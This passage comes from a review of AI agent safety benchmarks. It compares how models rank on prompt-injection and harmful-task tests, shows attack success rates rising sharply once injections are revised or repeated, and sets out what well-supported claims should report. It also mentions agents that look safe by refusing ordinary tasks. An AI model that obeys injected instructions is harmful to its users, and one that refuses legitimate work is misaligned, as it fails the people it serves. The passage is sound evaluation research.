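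Two further studies found that the top and bottom of a ranking are steadier than the middle. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 prompts for the judge. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.89, and nearly all the reversals involved models in the middle. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under several conditions, and one model moved nine places. These three studies deal with harmful requests or harmful output, so they apply to single benchmarks of malicious web content only by analogy.

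Rankings agree much less when the benchmarks measure different kinds of safety. Wang and colleagues ran 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes at a user's request. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm, the second least safe on InjecAgent, and the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. Its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of skill, since an agent that can't finish a harmful task scores as safer. Wang and colleagues had expected the benchmarks to differ, and they argue that a developer can't use one of these scores in place of another.

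Comparisons of only a few models can be misleading. Across seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

Li and colleagues report an even stronger disagreement, but it is probably unreliable. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no overall agreement among the rankings. In their figures, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed every injection in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent, while Grok 4.20, the least safe model on two of the other benchmarks, did best on AgentDojo. They treat this as a real vulnerability, but it would make more sense if the AgentDojo scores were reversed, with 100% meaning the model resisted every attack. Such a mistake wouldn't affect the close agreement within AgentDojo, where the rankings for banking, Slack, travel and office tasks had correlations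 of 0.76 to 0.92.

*BrowseSafe++* reports the clearest reversal for malicious web content. It used the same 1,024 tasks with fixed and revised injections. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with the original injection.

| Model | ASR with original injections (%) | ASR after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 65.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 78.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 30.66 |
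| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 92.87 |

The original injections worked on 21 tasks for Sonnet 5 and only 5 for GPT-5.5, which made Sonnet 5 look about four times as vulnerable. After revision, attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 less than half as often as against GPT-5.5. The difference on the original injections is probably not chance, but it reflects how the models handle weak attacks. A developer who chose between them using only the original injections would have picked GPT-5.5, which was more vulnerable to persistent attacks.

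A single benchmark can show that a model is clearly unsafe, or that a new version does worse on something the old one handled well. It is a poor basis for choosing between two models that both score near zero.

### What a well-supported claim would report

Saban recommends reporting a list of attack success rates, one for each setting, instead of a single rate, and naming the exact model versions. The list would be easier to read if it included the transfer gap for each new setting, such as GPT-5.4-mini's 92-point gap between ordinary recommendations and skills. It should also cover at least one setting that was absent from the model's defence training, as coding was for GPT-5.6.

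Each rate also needs a description of the system around the model. Nguyen and colleagues report the task, the agent program and the spending limit with every result, because models that took more steps on ordinary tasks also tended to have higher attack success rates. The rate also depends on how researchers judge success. In their benchmark, it was 19.6% when a language model acted as judge and 15.4% when fixed rules checked the final state of the computer.

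A benchmark should report the number of attack attempts alongside the success rate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes its tests of agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, with no change to the model, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also want benchmarks to include attackers who adapt to the defence.

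An agent can resist attacks by refusing to work. To detect this, Bhagwatkar and colleagues ask for three figures together: the attack success rate, the share of tasks completed under attack, and the share completed without an attack. Li and colleagues would add the rate at which the agent refuses harmless requests and a measure of how serious each failure is. Only two of the 40 benchmarks they examined weigh failures by severity, so the rest could count an unnecessary notification the same as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account.

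Li and colleagues also ask researchers to report 95% confidence intervals based on several runs and to check any language model used as a judge. The Wilson or Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend suit small tests, as long as the researchers also state how many of the cases are independent. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to state plainly what the score measures and how they calculated it, which would have exposed the problem with R-Judge's F1.

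A claim should also include the date of the test. Saban had planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which two of the six papers had attacked, but Anthropic withdrew it before the study was finished. A product may keep its name when the model behind it changes, and new attacks appear even when the model stays the same.
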